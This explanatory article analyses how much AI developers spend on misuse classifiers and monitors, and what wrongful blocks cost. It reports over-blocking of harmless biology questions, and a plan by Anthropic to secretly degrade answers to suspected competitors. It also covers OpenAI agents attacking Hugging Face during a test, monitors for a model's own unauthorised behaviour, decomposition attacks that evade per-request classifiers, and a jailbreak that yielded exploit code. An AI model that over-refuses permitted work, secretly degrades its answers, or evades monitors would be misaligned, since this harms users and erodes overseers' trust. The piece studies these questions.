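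Anthropic also compared 13,873 observations of malicious activity with MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of hacking techniques. Every observation matched a technique in the catalogue. The most dangerous attackers stood out because they used AI agents to coordinate the techniques, and the catalogue has no entry for that. A classifier that scores each action separately could easily miss that coordination too.

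A developer has to store requests in order to connect them. Many businesses had an arrangement called zero data retention, under which Anthropic checked their requests and answers and then discarded them. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, it ended this arrangement for its most capable models and began keeping the data for 30 days. Banks and other regulated companies objected because they have strict rules about who may hold their data.

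Anthropic's answer is Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, announced in September 2026. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that customers can store the data in their own cloud accounts, under their own encryption keys. Automated systems analyse a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop biological weapons or the use of stolen passwords. The customer's staff receive and investigate any warnings, and no Anthropic employee has to read the data. The Stack reports that OpenAI introduced a similar policy in August.

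The public beta opened on 23 November 2026, according to Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026). It covers requests made through Anthropic's main programming interface, but it doesn't automatically cover data stored by other features, such as uploaded files and the sessions of agents that Anthropic hosts. Warnings arrive as "Safety Cases", which describe the suspected problem without including the original requests or answers.

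It is too early to say how well this works. Anthropic's announcement gives no detection rate, and the company had already found the attacks in its threat report by other means. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) notes that Anthropic hasn't disclosed the length of the rolling window, so outsiders can't judge how well the system would detect a slow attack. Customers also need enough trained staff to investigate the warnings. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap sets a target of 1 January 2027 for a system that can investigate attacks with little or no human involvement.

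Any such monitor also needs a way to identify which requests belong together. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, tested ten monitoring policies in a setting where one attacker's requests can't be linked to each other. None stopped the attacks without refusing too many harmless requests. Even the policy that was given the exact purpose of each request failed, so a larger classifier's better understanding of single requests would not have been enough. Glukhov and colleagues had recommended treating misuse as a computer security problem, by controlling who can use a model as well as monitoring what they do. Checking customers' identities, for example, would make it easier to link their requests.

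## How much do developers spend on guarding, and what keeps it low?

Anthropic and OpenAI have published figures for the computation they use for guarding, ranging from about 1% to about 24%. These percentages can't be compared directly because they cover different systems and are shares of different totals. Developers have good reason to keep the share low, because classifiers run on all traffic and very little of it is harmful. Wrongly blocked requests can be a bigger problem than the computing bill. Anthropic received many complaints about them after it released Claude Fable 5.

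### The published figures

Anthropic's two figures, 23.7% for its 2025 classifiers and roughly 1% for its 2026 probe cascade, are shares of the cost of running the guarded model. OpenAI's misuse figure is for Safety Reasoner, an internal model that reads a written policy and reasons about whether a text breaks it. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that safety reasoning took up to 16% of total compute in some recent launches.

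OpenAI doesn't name those launches, and 16% is the top of a range. The company often starts a new model with strict policies and a lot of safety computation, then adjusts the policies as it learns the risks. Safety Reasoner also checks images and videos while OpenAI's systems generate them, so the 16% figure may have come from a product other than a chatbot.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computation as the work it monitors. This monitoring looks for unauthorised behaviour by OpenAI's own models during training and testing, rather than misuse by users.

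Suppose a developer spends $1 billion a year running a guarded model and earns $2 billion from it. Three of the four percentages apply directly to the $1 billion. OpenAI's 16% is a share of total compute, which presumably includes the safety reasoning itself. If the total consists only of the guarded model and the safety reasoning, the cost x in millions of dollars is given by

x ÷ (1,000 + x) = 0.16, so x ≈ 190.

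| Published figure | What it covers | Cost of guarding | Left after computing costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 23.7% (2025) | classifiers on Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $237 million | $763 million |
| OpenAI, about 20% (2026) | monitoring of its own models in training and testing | $200 million | $800 million |
| OpenAI, up to 16% (2025) | safety reasoning in some launches | $190 million | $810 million |
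| Anthropic, about 1% (2026) | probe cascade on Claude Opus 4 | $10 million | $990 million |

All four figures leave out staff, red-teaming and the production of training data, which can be expensive. In the month before releasing Fable 5, Anthropic moved people from other teams to double the number of researchers and engineers working on the model's cyber safeguards. A developer could therefore spend heavily on guarding even if guarding uses only about 1% of its computation.

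Google, Meta and xAI don't appear to have published comparable figures. Google's researchers have compared the cost of their probes with that of Gemini models, but that comparison doesn't show what share of the company's spending goes to guarding. Anthropic has given no figure for Fable 5 or for its later model Claude Opus 5. The newsletter article *Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes a probe that checks every request to Opus 5 and passes anything suspicious to a second model. The 1% system has the same design, but its cost could differ.

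### Why developers try to spend less

Suppose the $1 billion service handles 10 billion exchanges a year at 10 cents each, and 20 in every million, or 200,000, are harmful. With an overhead of 23.7%, the developer spends about $1,190 on guarding for each harmful exchange, whether or not the classifiers catch it. With an overhead of 1%, it spends $50. Much of the benefit goes to people who would otherwise have been victims of an attack, most of whom aren't the developer's customers. A company that considers only its own finances will therefore tend to spend less than would be best for society.

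Competition also pushes developers to keep the overhead low. A rival with an equally good model and no classifiers could make the same profit while charging about 12% less than a developer with the 23.7% overhead, but only 0.5% less than one with the 1% overhead.

Some rivals use no classifiers. IBM's *Can AI guardrails stop cyber threats?* gives the example of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai whose weights anyone can download. Jeff Crume, an IBM engineer, expects responsible companies to add guardrails and others not to. An attacker turned away by one company can then use an unguarded model, if it is capable enough for the task. This weakens the case for spending on guarding, unless the guarded model is much more capable than the unguarded ones. But Crume also thinks AI companies have realised that they will face a backlash if they don't add safeguards.

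Computing capacity can also be scarce. Anthropic expected so much demand for Fable 5 that it planned to remove the model from its subscription plans after two weeks and restore it when it had enough capacity. If a company has more customers than its machines can serve, a 23.7% overhead reduces the number of exchanges it can serve by about 19%, and a 1% overhead reduces it by about 1%.

Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic write that the 2025 system's overhead and refusal rate made it less practical to deploy. Because they cite the two problems together, this doesn't show that a 23.7% overhead would have been too much for a system that rarely blocked harmless requests.

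### Why the share may rise

More capable models give developers more to guard against. Before Fable 5, Anthropic's biology classifiers blocked a narrow set of requests related to weapons. At the launch, Anthropic said it was no longer certain that this was enough, partly because its models had become better at practical science. In one test, models of Fable 5's class predicted how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell, and outperformed specialised protein models without any training for the task. Gene therapy needs this ability, but the same ability could also help someone design a dangerous virus. Separating those two uses requires more knowledge of biology than recognising a request for a known weapon.

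Long agent sessions also make false alarms harder to tolerate. Suppose a classifier wrongly stops 0.05% of exchanges, and each exchange has the same independent chance of a false alarm. The chance of at least one in a session of n exchanges is

1 − 0.9995^n

The chance of at least one false alarm is 1% for a chat with 20 exchanges and 39% for an agent that takes 1,000 steps. In practice, false alarms cluster in certain subjects, so most sessions would have none and a few would have many. Still, a rate that hardly bothers people who chat could make an agent unreliable for work in biology or computer security. A developer could reduce the problem by sending flagged steps to a more capable classifier, but this would raise the overhead.

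OpenAI's monitoring shows how much computation a more thorough check can use. Activation probes score every token, then pass possible problems to automated investigators that use progressively more computation. The investigators examine the model's actions and reasoning over a whole sequence of work. The probes use almost no computation, so most of the 20% probably goes to the investigators. OpenAI says the total varies widely between kinds of work.

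OpenAI expanded this monitoring after July 2026, when its agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the four layers in place by October: probes, a model that reviews what they flag, an agent that investigates, and a further automated investigation. People respond to the findings. The post also covers customers' use of Astra, OpenAI's most capable model for cyberattacks.

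In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out safeguards for research, staff use and public release, where they are meant to prevent misuse as well as misbehaviour by the model. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* that a new control system can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of a command, and that OpenAI expects its demand for stronger safety evidence to slow releases. Applying monitoring as expensive as OpenAI's internal system to all customer traffic would cost the hypothetical service $200 million a year instead of $10 million.

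### When wrongful blocks cost more than computation

In the invented service, a classifier that wrongly refuses 0.05% of exchanges refuses 5 million a year. If the computing overhead is 1%, or $10 million, those refusals cost the developer more than the computing does if each loses more than $2 in business. The 2025 classifiers added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate. In this service, they would add 38 million refusals a year and $237 million in computing costs, so the refusals would be the larger cost if each lost more than about $6.

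Users usually still get an answer when Fable 5's classifiers flag a request. At the model's launch on 9 June 2026, the classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities by training another model on its answers. When a classifier flagged a request, the system told the user and passed the request to Claude Opus 4.8. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 lacked the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests. Most people with a harmless question would still get a useful answer, so each false alarm did less harm than a refusal.

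Anthropic said the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but didn't say how many of those sessions were harmless. A rate per session also can't be compared directly with a refusal rate per exchange. If sessions averaged 20 exchanges, and each exchange had the same chance of triggering a switch, 5% of sessions would correspond to about 0.26% of exchanges. In the invented service, that would be 26 million switches a year. If nearly all of them were mistakes and each lost the developer more than about 39 cents, they would cost more than a 1% computing overhead.

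The burden also varied widely between users, which the average doesn't show. Anthropic sent most biology and chemistry requests to the weaker model, so a biologist could hardly use Fable 5 for work, while a novelist might never notice the classifiers. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that even the question "What is protein?" triggered a switch to the weaker model the day after the launch, though Fable 5 soon answered it normally. Anthropic says it deliberately blocks a large fraction of low-risk cybersecurity requests, such as scanning publicly accessible systems, to reduce the number of dangerous ones that get through.

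AI researchers objected most strongly to Anthropic's plan to make Fable 5's answers worse, without telling the user, when the user seemed to be developing a competing language model with it. Understanding AI reports that the researcher Nathan Lambert called this "appalling" and that Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called it "shockingly hostile". The day after the launch, Anthropic said it would openly switch such users to Opus 4.8 instead. Switching users openly also makes errors easier to count. If a system secretly weakens its answers, customers can't tell a false alarm from a poor answer, and researchers can't trust their measurements of the model.

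On 7 August, Anthropic replaced the biology classifier with a narrower one that reduced biology-related switches by about 85% in its tests. Anthropic had rewritten the classifier's constitution with experts and retrained it to match, but doesn't mention making it larger. The 85% combines the effects of allowing more questions and of training the classifier to distinguish allowed from disallowed ones. Fable 5 still hands over questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design, so professional biologists gained much less than patients and students.

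The company says waiting for a better classifier would have delayed Fable 5 by weeks or months. It released the model early, and some of the drawbacks fell on people with harmless biology questions. Research time seems to have been scarcer than computation in this case.

### Did a weak classifier cause Fable 5's suspension?

Anthropic says a way to bypass the classifiers led to the suspension, but nothing it has published suggests that the classifiers failed because they were too small or it spent too little on them.

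The export controls of 12 June barred only foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards. ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"* attributes the controls to the Department of Commerce. Anthropic shut both models off for everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality immediately. According to Anthropic, the government's letter gave no details of its security concern, but the company understood from officials and a report it had reviewed that the concern was a jailbreak.

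Anthropic was more definite on 30 June, when it said that the order came after the government learned of the Amazon researchers' report. It described everything the researchers found as routine defensive work that its classifiers had blocked only as a precaution.

That description fits most of the finding, but Fable 5 also wrote code to exploit one flaw, which is harder to dismiss. In a list published after the model's return, Anthropic includes exploit development among the high-risk activities its classifiers are meant to block, so they seem to have missed this one output. The code probably gave attackers little help, since every other model Anthropic tried could write it too.

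The disagreement is partly about whether such a miss should count. Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks, which runs from CJS-0 to CJS-4, gives the lowest rating to any jailbreak that takes an attacker no further than existing tools, however easy it is to use. The Amazon finding would presumably get that rating if Anthropic's tests are right. But Anthropic published the draft after the dispute, so the scale is not a neutral standard for settling it. A government might reasonably worry that the same method would work on more dangerous tasks.

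Anthropic hasn't said whether the classifier it trained in response is larger than the old one. A larger classifier might have prevented the original bypass, but so might better training data.

The suspension cut off users for about 19 days. The invented service would earn about $104 million in that time, ten times the annual cost of a 1% overhead. The real loss would have been smaller because customers could use other Claude models. Still, the risk of a shutdown gives a company a commercial reason to spend more on guarding. That reason is weaker if the government acts on any narrow bypass, because Anthropic believes every safeguard in the industry has narrow bypasses and no developer can yet remove them all.

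### Standards of protection, not shares of computation

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bars the company from releasing a model with a "High" level of dangerous capability until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. This standard depends on how much risk remains, so a developer could meet it with a 1% overhead or fail to meet it with a 20% overhead. A group of company leaders recommends which safeguards a model needs, and OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation.

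Competition can also loosen such a standard. OpenAI says it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. A requirement to devote a fixed share of computation to guarding would be easier to check, but a developer could meet it with a large, badly trained classifier.

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework (2026) explains how the company's practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act. Neither law sets a share of computation that a developer must use to check its users' requests. Their computation thresholds determine which models the rules cover. California's act applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the European act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 poses systemic risk.

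OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. The ideal would be a safety case, a detailed argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable, as in aviation and nuclear power. A safety case for a misuse classifier would have to cover how often the classifier fails under attack, and the share of computation it uses could at most be supporting evidence.

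### Is a low share a fault?

A fall from 23.7% to 1% is an improvement if the protection stays the same, and Anthropic's bounties produced no sign that it had weakened. OpenAI's results also suggest that more computation doesn't always improve judgement. In its tests, two reasoning models trained to apply safety policies, with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters, were better at applying several policies at once than GPT-5, its much more capable general model. But OpenAI also found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can perform better than these reasoning models. A rule that rewarded developers for using a high share of computation on guarding could therefore push them towards the less accurate option.

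The argument against stopping at an overhead of 1% is that a developer could have used some of the saved compute for safety. For example, the second stage of the probe cascade could be as large as the guarded model for an overhead of about 5.5%. If that caught more attacks or wrongly blocked fewer biologists, stopping at 1% would be a mistake. Anthropic's bounties don't settle this, because Anthropic used them to compare the probe cascade with older systems, not with a version that uses more compute.

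Economic estimates favour spending far more on AI safety in general. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the value of about $10 million that US policymakers place on preventing one death. Avoiding a 1% risk of death is then worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year of US economic output per head. If the risk is spread over 20 years, this would justify spending about 5% of output every year, provided the spending works. Most versions of the full model justify spending at least 1% of output a year, even if they give no weight to the welfare of future generations.

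For comparison, Jones estimates that the United States gave up about 4% of its output during the Covid-19 pandemic to address a roughly 0.3% risk of death. In a 2026 article from Stanford's Graduate School of Business, he says the right amount for AI is "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

These estimates are shares of national output and cover all catastrophic risks from AI, including loss of control over the systems. They can't be converted into a share of a chatbot's computing bill, because one percent of US output is about $300 billion a year, many times what any classifier could cost. They also depend heavily on guesses about how likely a catastrophe is and how much spending would reduce the chance. Lashkari's *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”* praises the paper's simplicity but points to "huge uncertainty" about the underlying numbers.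 According to the newsletter Platypus Economics, Jones is now on leave from Stanford and working at Anthropic, though he wrote the research before that.

The same method still works for judging an increase in one developer's spending. Raising the invented service's overhead from 1% to 20% would cost another $190 million a year. At $10 million per life, preventing 19 deaths a year on average would justify that cost. If an attack would kill 100,000 people, lowering its annual probability by about 0.02 percentage points would be enough.

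That looks easy to achieve, but the risk has to fall for the whole world. If attackers who fail against one model succeed with another, the $190 million does little to reduce it. A stricter classifier may also cause deaths by slowing medical research, and Platypus Economics points out that better treatments are among the main benefits people hope for from AI. Airbags easily pass this kind of test. By the newsletter's figures, they cost Americans about $6 billion a year and save about 5,000 lives, or $1.2 million per life. Nobody has comparable figures for misuse classifiers, because no published study measures how many more attacks a developer would stop by spending 20% instead of 1%.
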